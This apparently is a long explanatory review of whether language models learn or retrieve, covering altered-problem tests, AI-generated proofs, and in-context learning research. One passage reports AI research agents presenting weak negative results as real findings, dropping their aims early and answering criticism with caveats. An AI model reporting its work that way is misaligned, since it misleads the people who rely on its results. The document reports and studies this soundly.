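Repeating the original tests would not settle the question either, because a newer model may have been trained on all three sets of altered problems. Wu and colleagues and Mirzadeh and colleagues published theirs, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release theirs by June 2025. A fair repeat needs new alterations, preferably ones that keep the difficulty the same, and should compare the same model's scores on the altered and unaltered problems.

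### Which training data do the answers depend on?

Another approach is to compare what a model does well with what its training data contained. A model with a general procedure for multiplication should multiply common numbers about as well as rare ones of similar size. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2022 study by Razeghi and others found that models did significantly better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their pretraining data. Small and round numbers are both more common and easier to calculate with, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

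Wu and colleagues found the same tendency with whole tasks. All four models did better in base 8 and base 16 than in base 9 or base 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10, but programmers use base 8 and base 16 much more. GPT-4 was also better at finding chords for the most common altered guitar tuning than for other altered tunings.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) reports a steep version of this relationship in vision. Models trained on images and captions needed exponentially more examples of a concept to achieve steady gains in performance on it. For example, if ten times as many pictures of an animal added five points, another five would take a hundred times the original number. This suggests that pretraining uses examples inefficiently, but the finding is about recognising and drawing things, which may differ from working out a rule in text.

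A link with frequency doesn't show what a model learned from its training documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates which pretraining documents most affected a model's answers. The influential documents for factual questions tended to state the fact, while those for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or code.

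A method learned this way works on new numbers, but it is still stored knowledge, so these results fit Chollet's account well. They also help explain why models have trouble with base 9, since a model that learns methods from demonstrations will learn a method less reliably when demonstrations of it are rare.

Tracing is less informative about problems that need a new method. To test whether models can solve those, researchers need problems for which nobody has written down a solution.

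### Proofs that nobody had written

Unsolved mathematical problems meet that condition. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 new results, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove since about 2009.

The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknown whole numbers, in clock arithmetic with p numbers. If every equation can be satisfied at once, the problem is easy, because choosing one unknown determines all those connected to it. The conjecture is that when only 99 percent of the equations can be satisfied together, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent is NP-hard for large enough p. A fast general method for finding such values would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of problems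 that most experts believe have none.

Mathematicians prove results like this by translating a problem known to be hard into equations of the required form. They use a code that spreads each possible answer over many unknowns, so that checking a few unknowns is likely to expose a false answer. Earlier attempts used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard code, but could not overcome the limitations of either.

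The AI proof uses a different code. Moshkovitz at first called it "completely new" and "bizarre", in remarks that Aaronson quotes, and complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without help from an AI model. After studying it with other specialists for weeks, she more calmly described the innovation as a new construction she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", in a talk announcement that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The name suggests that the code develops a known idea, but the code also gets past obstacles that had stopped the people who knew that idea best.

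Human researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

Another result from the October release is a method for multiplying two square tables of numbers, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. With the schoolbook method, tables ten times as wide take about 1,000 times as much work. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that reduces this factor to about 640, and later researchers reduced it to about 236. OpenAI's method reduces it to about 178, because the work grows with the width to the power 9/4. In November, OpenAI's AI also proved that no method can have a smaller exponent.

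In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues say they were extremely confident that the best exponent was 2. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer. He had also expected that proving any limit above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

These proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat known solutions, because no training document could have contained a proof that nobody had found. The models probably combined known techniques to some extent, but mathematicians do that too, and Chollet himself counts such recombination as synthesis rather than retrieval.

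### What the proofs do not test

The proofs are much weaker evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar skill from little experience. Mathematics is one of the subjects developers train models on most heavily, including through reinforcement learning. A model that proves a theorem may be extending skills developed through training on an immense number of problems, in a field whose definitions and standard techniques it has already learned.

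In Chollet's formula, the high generalisation difficulty of such a proof raises the model's score, but all the relevant knowledge and practice the model brought to the problem lower it. The proofs therefore show that the model reached extraordinary skill, but not whether it learned efficiently.

Computation also matters. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof on this scale doesn't show how well a model would do with three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle.

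A list of successes also leaves out the failures. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he was surprised not to find it in OpenAI's October release, since he assumed OpenAI had tried it. A month later, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, using an internal Claude model and its own harness. Aaronson did not know how much the harness had contributed.

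The model's argument in that case was new, but human experts soon understood it and wrote an exposition of it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

Nor do the proofs refute the strong claim, because they come from finished systems and not from base models that differ only in scale.

### Problems without a proof checker

Formal mathematical proofs have the further advantage that a program can check them, so a developer can let a model try many times and keep the proofs that pass. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that models have made rapid progress on tasks like this, where success is easy to verify, and that a "growing chasm" separates such tasks from open-ended ones. In an open-ended task, someone has to judge what is worth attempting, which evidence would settle the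 question and whether the result is any good.

They base this partly on an experiment all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two AI papers to an agent, a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

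The agents handled all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

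How the agents handled criticism is the part most relevant to adaptation. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They had feedback on an unfamiliar problem and plenty of time to use it, but they did not learn much from it. The logs are more informative about adaptation than a finished proof because they record how the agents responded to what they had found.

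Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original harness probably didn't cause them. By August 2026 they were planning to repeat the experiment with newer models.

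Agents do succeed at some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable. The task was long and messy, but the agent did not have to decide whether it had discovered anything.

The experiments are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is widening. To show that it is widening, researchers would have to measure performance on both kinds of task over time, on comparable scales, and a failed research project in mid-2026 is only one data point.

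Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended also doesn't determine whether it is familiar to a model. Base-9 addition is easy to verify, yet GPT-4 usually got it wrong in 2023. Writing a conventional short story is open-ended, but models have been trained on millions of examples. A convincing test of adaptation could use tasks with checkable answers if the tasks are new to the model and the test records how much experience the model needs to learn them.

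## Is in-context learning real learning or retrieval of learned tasks?

In-context learning comes close to such a test, because the prompt contains all the experience the model gets with the task, and researchers can count the examples. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will continue with "dog" without any change to its weights. Both sides of the argument about scale cite this ability. Defenders of scaling, including the OpenAI researchers who introduced GPT-3, see it as learning a task from a few examples. Critics reply that GPT-3 could already translate French, so the examples may only have indicated which skill to use.

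In task recognition, a model uses the prompt to identify a task it already learned in training. In task learning, it uses the prompt to infer a rule it had not already learned. A correct answer alone does not show which of the two occurred.

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that a language model answering a prompt is usually doing "static inference". He argued that the model is frozen, so it learns nothing on the fly and its state does not adapt to the task. But only the weights are frozen. The activations, the numbers a network calculates while processing a prompt, depend on all the text processed so far. By the time the model reaches "chien", the two earlier translations have changed its internal state. This answers Chollet's claim about the state, but it does not show that the model is learning, because retrieving a stored task would also change the activations.

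### Choosing among stored tasks

According to the retrieval account, a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which task it is facing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography often gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that can recognize a biography predicts the next word better, so pretraining teaches it to identify the kind of text it has been given. When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

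Xie and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating probabilities in the light of evidence. The model's prediction is an average over the tasks it might be facing, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the task being to name a nationality, and each example is four times as probable if that is the task as it would be otherwise. If the examples are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four:

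| Examples seen | Odds in favour of the task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 97% |

The retrieval account explains well why a few examples are often enough. A model would need a great many examples to learn to name nationalities from scratch, but only three or four to identify that task among those it has already learned.

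A prompt made of examples differs from ordinary text because it jumps between unrelated subjects. A biography, for instance, wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of text, a model still identifies the right task given enough examples, as long as each one supplies more evidence about the task than the jumps obscure. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar result for models pretrained on a mixture of tasks, and concluded that in-context learning has more to do with identifying the task than with learning it.

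Unfamiliar wording does not necessarily prevent this. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "please revert with the numbers", which in Indian English is a request for a reply, although a model trained on code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. In their analysis, an odd instruction used consistently counts against the right task by a fixed amount, while the evidence from examples keeps growing as more are given. If the wording made the right task 64 times less likely in the calculation above, three more examples would restore the odds.

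### Can a model infer a task it has never met?

A model that could only choose among its training tasks would never infer a new one, because the new task would have a prior probability of zero and examples can only multiply that probability. Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the model has already seen the task. They also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five hidden patterns. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples when the prompts used those patterns, but in-context learning failed when the prompts used five new ones.

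The answer then depends on which tasks the model treats as possible. For the invented notation in which 1 ◊ 4 = 6 and 3 ◊ 2 = 8, one model might hold a list of rules from training, including "double the first number and add the second". Another might consider every rule of the form "multiply the first number by a, multiply the second by b, and add", with some probability for every a and b. Given a few examples, the first model could find only the rules on its list, while the second could discover that a is 7 and b is −3, even if no training document had used that rule. Both would be doing Bayesian inference, so evidence that models are Bayesian doesn't show that they only retrieve learned tasks.

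Real language models may not be strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which for this kind of data requires a model's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data.

### Examples with random labels

If models recognise tasks instead of learning them, the examples in a prompt may not need correct labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 sets of questions, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and completing sentences. They gave language models of up to 175 billion parameters 16 examples each, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a prompt might label a positive film review as negative.

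Performance dropped by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Other features of the examples mattered more. With standard prompting, replacing the possible labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. The examples seemed mainly to show the model what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

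This is good evidence of task recognition, but it does not show that models cannot learn tasks. Pretraining had probably included all these kinds of task, and someone who understands film reviews would suspect a mistake if a rave were marked "negative". The labels also mattered in some cases. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on the classification tasks when every label was wrong.

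Researchers can test whether a model can learn from labels only if the labels contain information the model doesn't already have. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on a small network that had to infer from examples how to sort inputs into two groups. The network's accuracy was 78 percent with the correct labels and 50 percent, no better than guessing, with shuffled ones.

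### Fitting functions a model has never seen

The evidence for task learning comes largely from small networks, because researchers can control all of their training data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a network of 9.5 million parameters on linear functions. Each function multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own weight and added the results. Every prompt used a new random set of weights, and the network had to infer the function from examples of inputs and outputs.

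Twenty exact examples are just enough to determine 20 unknown weights. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have been looking up functions from training, because the best fit among the 32 million sets of weights it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2. The network did about as well when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 sets, where the best fit would have given an error of 0.5.

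They trained similar networks on more complicated functions. One learned to use 100 examples to infer a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. On the trees in the experiment, it did better than the standard tree-fitting algorithms they tried.

The first network was trained only to fit linear functions, which it did 32 million times. The weights it had to find were new, but the procedure for finding them was learned, so a critic can fairly call that procedure stored knowledge. Unlike the clock-arithmetic routine, however, this procedure is a method of learning from examples. A model can therefore retrieve a routine and learn with it at the same time, and this would count towards intelligence under Chollet's 2019 definition.

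### One step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a network with fixed weights could carry out a learning algorithm. While the network reads a prompt, its attention layers can imitate gradient descent, the algorithm that set those weights in training.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x and the prompt gives two examples: an input of 1 with an output of 3, and an input of 2 with an output of 6. A learner models the rule as y = wx and starts with w = 0. It measures its error on N examples as

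L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces this error:

new w = w − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.2 and N = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The learner predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are −3 and −6.
2. It multiplies each error by the matching input, which gives −3 and −12, and adds them to get −15.
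3. It multiplies the total by −0.2/2, so w rises from 0 to 1.5.
4. For a new input of 4, it now predicts 6. The right answer is 12, so one step has taken it halfway.

Because w started at zero, the prediction for a new input x can also be written as

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention layer can do this calculation. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. It then multiplies each product by that example's output, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 and 8 × 6 = 48. Adding these and multiplying by 0.1 gives 6. The layer reaches the same answer without computing w or changing its own weights. Another layer can take another step, which would bring the prediction to 9.

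Attention layers can perform gradient descent, but training might not lead them to do so. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on regression problems. A single layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent, and networks with more layers learned a refined version that outperformed plain gradient descent.

The researchers left out softmax, a step in standard attention layers, and most of their networks contained only attention layers. They suspected that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

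### Induction heads

Induction heads are another, much simpler mechanism. If a story introduces someone called Zorvath Keln and later mentions "Zorvath" again, the next word is probably "Keln". To predict it, an earlier attention layer records the previous token at each position. The induction head, in a later layer, then finds positions where that previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. This works for names that appeared nowhere in the training data, because it depends only on repetition within the prompt.

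An induction head can also track how often one token follows another in the prompt. If B has followed A three times and C has followed A once, the head can give B a probability of 75 percent after the next A. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent within the prompt.

Finding a match and copying what followed it is a general but limited procedure. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) points out that ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that copies the output of a similar example from one that combines information from several. Suppose a prompt states that "dax" means jump, "dax fep" means jump three times and "wif" means walk. A model that combines these will translate "wif fep" as "walk three times", while one that copies the closest example may answer "jump three times". The paper uses a test with made-up words for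 which copying and combining give different answers, so researchers can track which one a model relies on as it trains.

### How many training tasks does it take?

Whether a small network retrieves or learns can depend on how varied its training was. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained each network on a fixed number of linear functions with eight weights, and varied that number between networks. They compared each network with two ideal strategies. The retrieval strategy considers only the functions from training and averages them according to how well they fit the examples. The other strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any weights.

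Networks trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the retrieval strategy, doing as well as possible on those functions and badly on new ones. Networks trained on more functions behaved more like ridge regression. Further training on the same functions moved a network closer to the retrieval strategy if the number of functions was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression if it was above. Networks above the threshold solved new problems almost as well as any method could.

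Networks trained on more functions than the threshold generalised even though retrieval would have given them a lower training loss. They inferred functions that an ideal learner who knew only the training functions would have given zero probability. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Larger networks had a higher threshold, perhaps because they had more room to store individual functions.

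In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of networks that could both retrieve learned tasks and learn from context. They trained two-layer networks on Markov chains, sequences where the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. To predict the next symbol, a network can identify the chain and recall its table, or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one so far.

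The two methods used different circuits. The counting circuit was an induction head. The retrieval circuit built an internal description of the chain from the whole sequence, then used it to change how later layers processed the current symbol. Its state adapted to the task, even though it could handle only chains it had memorised. Retrieval can identify a known chain from a shorter sequence than counting needs to estimate the chain's table, so fast adaptation on a single test may be a sign of retrieval.

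### Why the ability appears and sometimes fades

Language models aren't explicitly trained to learn from their prompts, so something in ordinary text must lead them to do it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause by training networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one to identify. To test in-context learning, they gave arbitrary labels to characters the network had never seen. To test stored knowledge, they asked about familiar characters that were not among the eight.

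In-context learning improved when several copies of a character appeared in the same sequence, and when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600. It also improved when a character's label could change between sequences. Natural text has all these properties. For example, a rare surname may be absent from thousands of documents, then appear ten times in one, so looking back at how the document has used it helps a model predict the text. These results support Branwen's argument that predicting varied text teaches a model to learn from context.

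In most of these experiments, changes that improved in-context learning made the network worse at storing labels in its weights. The network did both well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time, did not develop in-context learning from the same kind of data. That may be specific to this task, since Xie and colleagues found that recurrent networks did better than transformers on their artificial text.

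In-context learning can also disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on artificial data that the networks could predict either from context or from stored knowledge. Across a range of model sizes, the networks first learned in context, then relied on stored knowledge instead, while the training loss was still falling.

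Gibson and colleagues found the same pattern with an intermediate number of Markov chains. The network first learned to count and could handle new chains. With further training it memorised the chains it was trained on, which lowered its training loss but ruined its performance on new ones. When there were too many chains to memorise reliably, it appeared to keep counting indefinitely. Large language models train on far too much text to memorise, which may be why the ability persists in them.

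### Outside the training mixture

A network that handles new functions from a familiar family may still fail on a new family. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a network of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. From a few points, it could identify whether the curve was a line or a wave and continue it accurately. But when the points came from the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions became erratic unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves that were much faster or slower than almost all those in training.

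This failure shows that in-context learning does not automatically extend to combinations of learned functions. Someone who understood both lines and waves might well notice that a curve was the sum of the two, whereas the network seems to have chosen between them without combining them. But its training had never rewarded combining functions, and it had to answer immediately, with no chance to subtract the line and examine what remained. A model trained on many kinds of combination might not fail.

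Tong and colleagues analyse a model that can take a task in stages. It still cannot select a complete task with zero prior probability, but it may be able to carry out that task as a series of familiar ones, such as extracting an entry from a record, converting it and checking the result. Errors accumulate from step to step, so a single unfamiliar or unstable step can make the whole task fail. The analysis assumes that someone has already supplied the plan, so it leaves open the part that matters most to Chollet, which is finding the plan, or what he calls program synthesis.

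### Tests on large language models

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, put the question to full-sized language models. He defines learning as reaching a low error that holds up even when the new cases come from a different distribution from the examples. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros or whether a path through a maze was valid. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

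Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was usually highest at 50 or 100. Given enough examples, the models did almost as well when de Wynter replaced the written instructions with random words. They must therefore have inferred what to do from the examples, although some of the tasks may have appeared in their training data.

The models did much better on some tasks than on similar ones. With the best prompt for each task, average accuracy was 94 percent at spotting a fixed sequence of letters but only 63 percent at checking maze paths, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the models had to calculate a vending machine's balance, accuracy stayed below about 20 percent however many examples they saw. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples. The average decline was small, but it was larger when the models wrote out their reasoning.

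de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. His standard is demanding, since all but one of the conventional machine-learning methods he used for comparison also got worse when the test cases changed. Those methods beat the models' average accuracy on half the tasks where he made the comparison, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while no prompt had more than 100. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study excluded reasoning models, which he expected to do better but to remain brittle.

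Niu et al. (2025) concluded in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether a model can absorb new information from the prompt and not just continue a pattern. Its tasks include applying the laws of an entirely fictional legal system and finding the rules behind a large set of experimental data. Because models solve some of these tasks, *CL-bench* takes the results as evidence of an early ability to learn from context, though it still calls context learning a bottleneck. A model cannot retrieve the contents of an invented legal code from its training, but it can still apply the code using reasoning skills it learned there.

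### Which disagreements are about the word "learning"?

If learning requires a lasting change, in-context learning does not qualify, because the model itself retains nothing once the prompt is gone. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition and discusses in-context learning under the heading "Learning, not Training", though it compares the model's forgetting to a loss of long-term memory. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) likewise titled their paper *Learning without training*. Both definitions describe the same facts, so no experiment could show that one of them is correct.

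Chollet has not applied the stricter definition consistently. He cited frozen weights as a reason to deny that a model was learning, but later counted written-out reasoning as test-time adaptation, even though that leaves the weights unchanged too. In the 2024 interview he also placed language models and program search on a single spectrum, which would make the difference between retrieval and synthesis one of degree. He said a language model combines a huge set of stored programs in shallow ways, while program search combines a small set deeply.

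Whether fitting a new function from a familiar family counts as learning a new task is also partly a matter of definition. People who agree that Garg and colleagues' network found unfamiliar weights by a well-practised method may still disagree about whether to call that learning a new task.

Other parts of the dispute concern behaviour. Researchers can test whether a model follows examples that contradict a task it already knows, how many examples it needs, and how far a new task can depart from the training tasks before performance collapses. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes this last limit as a subject of continuing research. In small networks this limit depends heavily on the variety of the training tasks. The thresholds for linear functions and Markov chains don't carry over to large language models, whose training text contains an unknown number of tasks of very different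 kinds. The argument from zero probability applies only to tasks that a model can neither place in a familiar family nor build from familiar steps, and nobody knows how many such tasks there are.

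## Does in-context learning improve as models grow?

Larger base models get more out of the examples in a prompt, at least on some tasks. It is less clear whether they learn more from the examples or only make better use of what they already know. If they do learn more from the same prompt, that would count against the strong claim that scaling adds knowledge but no ability to adapt, whatever we call in-context learning.

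### The GPT-3 results

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested each model with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, and scores with examples rose faster.

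The average combines tasks with very different results. The table gives the smallest and largest models' percentages of correct answers with no examples and with 15 to 100.

| Task | Smallest, without | Smallest, with | Largest, without | Largest, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 67.2 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
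| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.7 | 2.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 42.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 41.5 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 4.2 | 7.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 33.4 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 36.8 |

The symbol task comes closest to a test of adaptation. The model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". With 100 examples, the model with 13 billion parameters got 27 percent right, and the largest got 67 percent. Brown and colleagues concluded that the largest model seemed to learn this task from the prompt, because it could seldom do it without examples and such an artificial task is unlikely to appear in the training text, though they could not rule that out completely.

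But a smaller model may have found the rule without being able to carry it out. Reversing a word is an easy rule to grasp, yet even the largest model got only 0.4 percent right when given 100 examples. GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to know how each token is spelled before it can rearrange the letters. Some of the improvement on the symbol task may therefore come from better knowledge of spelling.

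The results on factual questions show more clearly why a growing benefit from examples need not mean better learning. On WebQuestions, the benefit grew from about 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in the largest. The 64 solved questions in the prompt are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to new ones. They probably showed it what sort of answer to give, which helps more if the model knows more answers. On TriviaQA, the benefit fell from 16 points at 13 billion parameters to 7 at 175 billion.

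Brown and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to solve word puzzles and use made-up words on the spot, whereas it must have learned to translate during pretraining.

### Reversing the labels

Researchers can separate recognition from learning by making the examples contradict what the model already knows. Suppose a prompt contains these film reviews:

- "A joy from start to finish" → negative
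- "I wanted my money back" → positive
- "The best cast in years" → negative
- "Two hours of boredom" → positive
- "A clever, charming film" → ?

A model that uses the examples only to recognise the task will see that it should judge sentiment, and will answer "positive". A model that learns the rule in the prompt will answer "negative". One answer could be luck, so researchers ask about many reviews and score the answers against the true sentiment. For a model that is normally 90 percent accurate, the results would mean:

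| Accuracy with reversed labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 90% | The model recognises the task and ignores the labels |
| About 50% | The labels disrupt the old rule, but the model does not adopt the new one |
| About 10% | The model follows the new rule as reliably as it normally follows the old one |

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples of each label. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels. Larger ones tended to follow the examples, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7 percent.

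OpenAI had not disclosed that model's size, so its result is weak evidence about scale. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50 percent. Wei and colleagues therefore called it a "small" model, which is circular because they were testing whether size explains the behaviour. Google's PaLM models provide a cleaner comparison because they had the same training data at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They showed the same trend, with accuracy falling as low as 31 percent.

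Later training can hide this ability. After Google trained the PaLM models to follow instructions, none of them fell below 50 percent. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored the ability at every model size, even though none of those tasks used reversed labels. A model that still labels a good review "positive" after seeing reversed labels may therefore be able to learn the rule but tend to follow its earlier training.

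Small models still struggle with this test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52 percent of their answers on two sets of film reviews matched the reversed labels, which is close to guessing. The paper also stresses that their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

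*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) likewise found that labels in the prompt affect a model's predictions but can't easily override its preferences from pretraining completely.

### Labels that mean nothing

Reversed labels require a model to learn a new rule and suppress an old one, whereas the labels "foo" and "bar" only require it to learn the new rule. Wei and colleagues found that replacing the original labels with these hurt small models much more than large ones. Larger models also gained more from each additional example, as the scaling hypothesis predicts.

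Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used meaningless labels to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They tested base models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions. Each model saw three kinds of prompt:

- Correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels, which leave the model with recognition alone.
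- Abstract labels, such as 0 and 1, without any instructions. The researchers randomly chose what each number stood for in every prompt, so the model had to learn the labels from the examples.

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, and larger models did about equally well. With abstract labels, accuracy rose markedly with size, and more examples helped only the large models. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and an OPT model with 66 billion parameters did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model did not quite match its accuracy with correct labels, but larger LLaMA models still did better than smaller ones.

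This is some of the best evidence against the strong claim, because the models had no later training that could explain the difference. But they did not have to learn much. Two labels can be assigned in only two ways, so choosing the right one takes one bit of information. The model also has to infer that the labels stand for sentiment and not, say, length, but it already has a concept of sentiment. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

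Their finding that recognition does not improve with size is also doubtful. Random labels are misleading as well as uninformative, and Wei and colleagues found that large models are more likely to follow the labels in the prompt. A larger model might recognise the task better but be misled more often, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. GPT-3's results on the last-word task suggest that some kinds of recognition improve with size. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points, probably because it could not interpret the format, but raised the largest model's score by 10.

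### Larger models are easier to mislead

Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* that smaller models concentrate on the most important features of the data, while larger ones take in more features, including irrelevant ones. This makes larger models more responsive to a prompt but also more vulnerable to noise. For example, if four of the 16 reviews in a prompt had the wrong labels, a model that relied on its pretraining might do better than one that learned closely from the examples.

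Being easier to mislead is therefore partly a result of being able to learn, so a test with noisy examples could make the better learner look worse.

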